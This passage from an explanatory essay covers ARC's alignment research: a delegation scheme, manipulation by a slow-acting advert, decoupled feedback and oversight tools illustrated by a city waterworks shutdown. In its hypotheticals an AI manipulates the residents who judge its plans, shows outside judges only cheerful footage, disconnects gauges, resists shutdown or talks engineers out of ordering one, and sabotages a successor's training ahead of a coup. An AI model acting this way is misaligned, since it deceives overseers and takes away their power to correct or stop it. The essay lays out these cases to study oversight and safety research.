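She could delegate to somebody else if she expected to die or thought that person would make wiser decisions. Since actions have uncertain results, she would be choosing between sets of possible people with different probabilities. A future self might also wish the AI had acted differently earlier, perhaps by buying food while the shops were open. Christiano and colleagues wanted the AI to learn from such complaints, but they had not worked out how.

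The chain could be very long, and small mistakes could add up. If each handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the process badly wrong, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 handovers would be about 63%. Christiano and colleagues answered that people already live with this risk, because their choices each day affect who they will be the next day. They weren't sure that the process would lead somewhere good, with or without AI.

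The Alignment Research Center didn't expect the AI to predict future people's opinions in any detail. The AI would only have to keep people safe, gain resources they could use later, and wait for them to decide what they wanted. Almost any future person would be unhappy to find that people had lost control, so the AI could plan to avoid that without knowing much else about what future people would think. This approach assumes that an AI can compete for resources without putting people in danger, and that people will accept an AI that mostly waits for instructions on harder questions.

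### An advert with no visible effect

The delegation scheme is vulnerable to manipulation like the paperclip advert, which takes five years to convince its viewer that a world full of paperclips is excellent. She is healthy and free on every day in between, so her earlier self has no reason to distrust her. An AI following the scheme would therefore act on her final judgement and help to create that world.

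Narrow elicitation can't detect this because the advert works through details of the viewer's mind that she would normally attribute to chance, like the reason Bob picked 7. She could ask any number of plain questions and get true answers without discovering the influence. With a more ambitious version of ELK, she might learn about influences she would disapprove of, but ARC did not expect the methods in its report to achieve that.

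Its remedy of comparing many possible futures relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody carefully selects for it. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 adverts that seemed equally harmless to her. She would rate the paperclip world 10 out of 100 after seeing any one of 999 of them, and 100 after seeing the other. An AI that consulted only the version of her who saw that other advert would rate the world 100. An AI that averaged over all 1,000 versions would rate it 10.09, so it would gain almost nothing by showing her that advert.

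The remedy is harder to apply when somebody else chooses the advert. The AI then has to consider what else that person could have shown her. Christiano and colleagues hoped that an AI as capable as the manipulator could do this, or could at least reason in general terms about what a manipulator might be selecting for. They thought this was plausible but far from certain.

They also had to allow for cases in which the unusual outcome is the right one, such as when people stay sane because they breathe ordinary air. The AI could depart from the average to favour the situation closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. But it should not favour a situation just because it would have happened by default, since a manipulator might have arranged the default.

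The viewer no longer has to recognise manipulation, but she has to trust the AI's account of what she would have thought in other circumstances. Nobody can check most of these answers later, because almost none of those circumstances will occur.

### Judging a future from outside it

An AI might also manipulate the people who judge its work. Suppose a city asks an AI to increase its wealth and rewards it according to how satisfied the residents will be in ten years. Plan A makes the city rich, and its residents would rate the result 7 out of 10. Plan B leaves the city poor but persuades its residents to be pleased with very little, so they would rate it 10. If the residents under each plan judge their own future, plan B would earn the AI more reward.

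Decoupled feedback separates the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. The AI could ask plan A's residents to judge plan B. If those residents learned that plan B's city would be poor and its people misled, they might give plan B a score of only 2. Making plan B's residents easier to please would no longer raise its score. Christiano and colleagues call this a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018.

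The outside judges know only what the AI tells them about the other future. If the AI passes on only plan B's cheerful footage, they may approve of the plan too. Decoupling removes the reward for changing the judges' tastes, but it still needs ELK to prevent the AI from deceiving them. The choice of judges also matters, because plan B's residents might dislike plan A, and people in different futures may reasonably want different things.

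In 2026, an ARC researcher writing about the organisation's plans saw a real technical problem in getting AIs to make the world better by the user's eventual judgement without influencing her to judge it favourably. He preferred a modest version of indirect normativity to one that imagines a committee of the thousand greatest minds. Under the modest version, an AI would follow its user's present preferences, help her stay safe and learn about the world, and leave hard questions to her future self.

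To train an AI towards this goal, ARC would need an exact mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs or states of the world. The function could be far too slow to use in practice, but it would have to be well defined. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. It requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of the field, and he thinks few people currently have both.

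### Answers, alarms and failure rates

ARC's research could give overseers several different kinds of help, and success with one would not guarantee the others.

| Product | What overseers would learn | How they could use it | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, from ELK | The truth about plain facts they ask about | Reject a plan with bad consequences | Anything they don't think to ask |
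| A warning flag, from anomaly detection | That a good-looking result has an unusual cause | Stop and investigate | What the cause is, or whether it is harmful |
| An estimated failure rate, from a mechanistic estimator | How often a defined catastrophe is likely to happen | Choose a safer model, or train the model to lower the rate | Which case will fail, and how often failures outside the definition will happen |

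Suppose the engineers at the city's waterworks want to shut down the AI for a week. If it answered honestly, they could ask whether any valve would open while it was off, and learn about the scheduled job they had forgotten. They might learn from a warning flag that the gauges would show closed valves for an unusual reason, but not that the AI had disconnected the gauges. An estimated failure rate might show them that a shutdown would cause a flood about once in 10,000 attempts, but not whether this shutdown would cause one.

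None of these products would make the AI willing to stop, since it could truthfully answer every question about a plan to resist shutdown and still carry it out. ARC also designed narrow elicitation to reveal facts about the outside world, not the AI's aims, but Christiano's argument that overseers could correct a slightly flawed AI relied on asking about those aims. With narrow elicitation, the engineers would have to ask something like "If we order a shutdown at noon, will the pumps still be running at one o'clock?" If the answer is yes, they can reject the plan, as long as they ask before the AI is in a position to stop them.

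The delegation scheme doesn't guarantee obedience either. The AI follows the predicted judgement of the last person in the chain, so it might ignore an order today because it expects later people to be glad it did. Developers who want an AI to stop whenever its current overseers tell it to would have to add that requirement separately.

An estimated failure rate comes closest to filling this gap, because developers could count resistance to shutdown as a catastrophe and train the AI to make it rarer. ARC already wants its estimates to cover indirect dangers, such as an AI that sabotages the training of its successor, which then stages a coup. But developers would have to define resistance precisely. An AI that takes a minute to close the valves safely before stopping is probably doing what the engineers want. Training on a narrow definition could also leave untouched an AI that persuades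 the engineers never to order a shutdown, which may be a form of resistance even though the AI disobeys no one.

The engineers also need the power to act on what they learn. If the city has no other way to run its water supply, they may have to leave the AI on even after learning from an honest answer or an alarm that something is wrong. They would need manual controls, staff who know how to use them, and permission from the city to switch the AI off.
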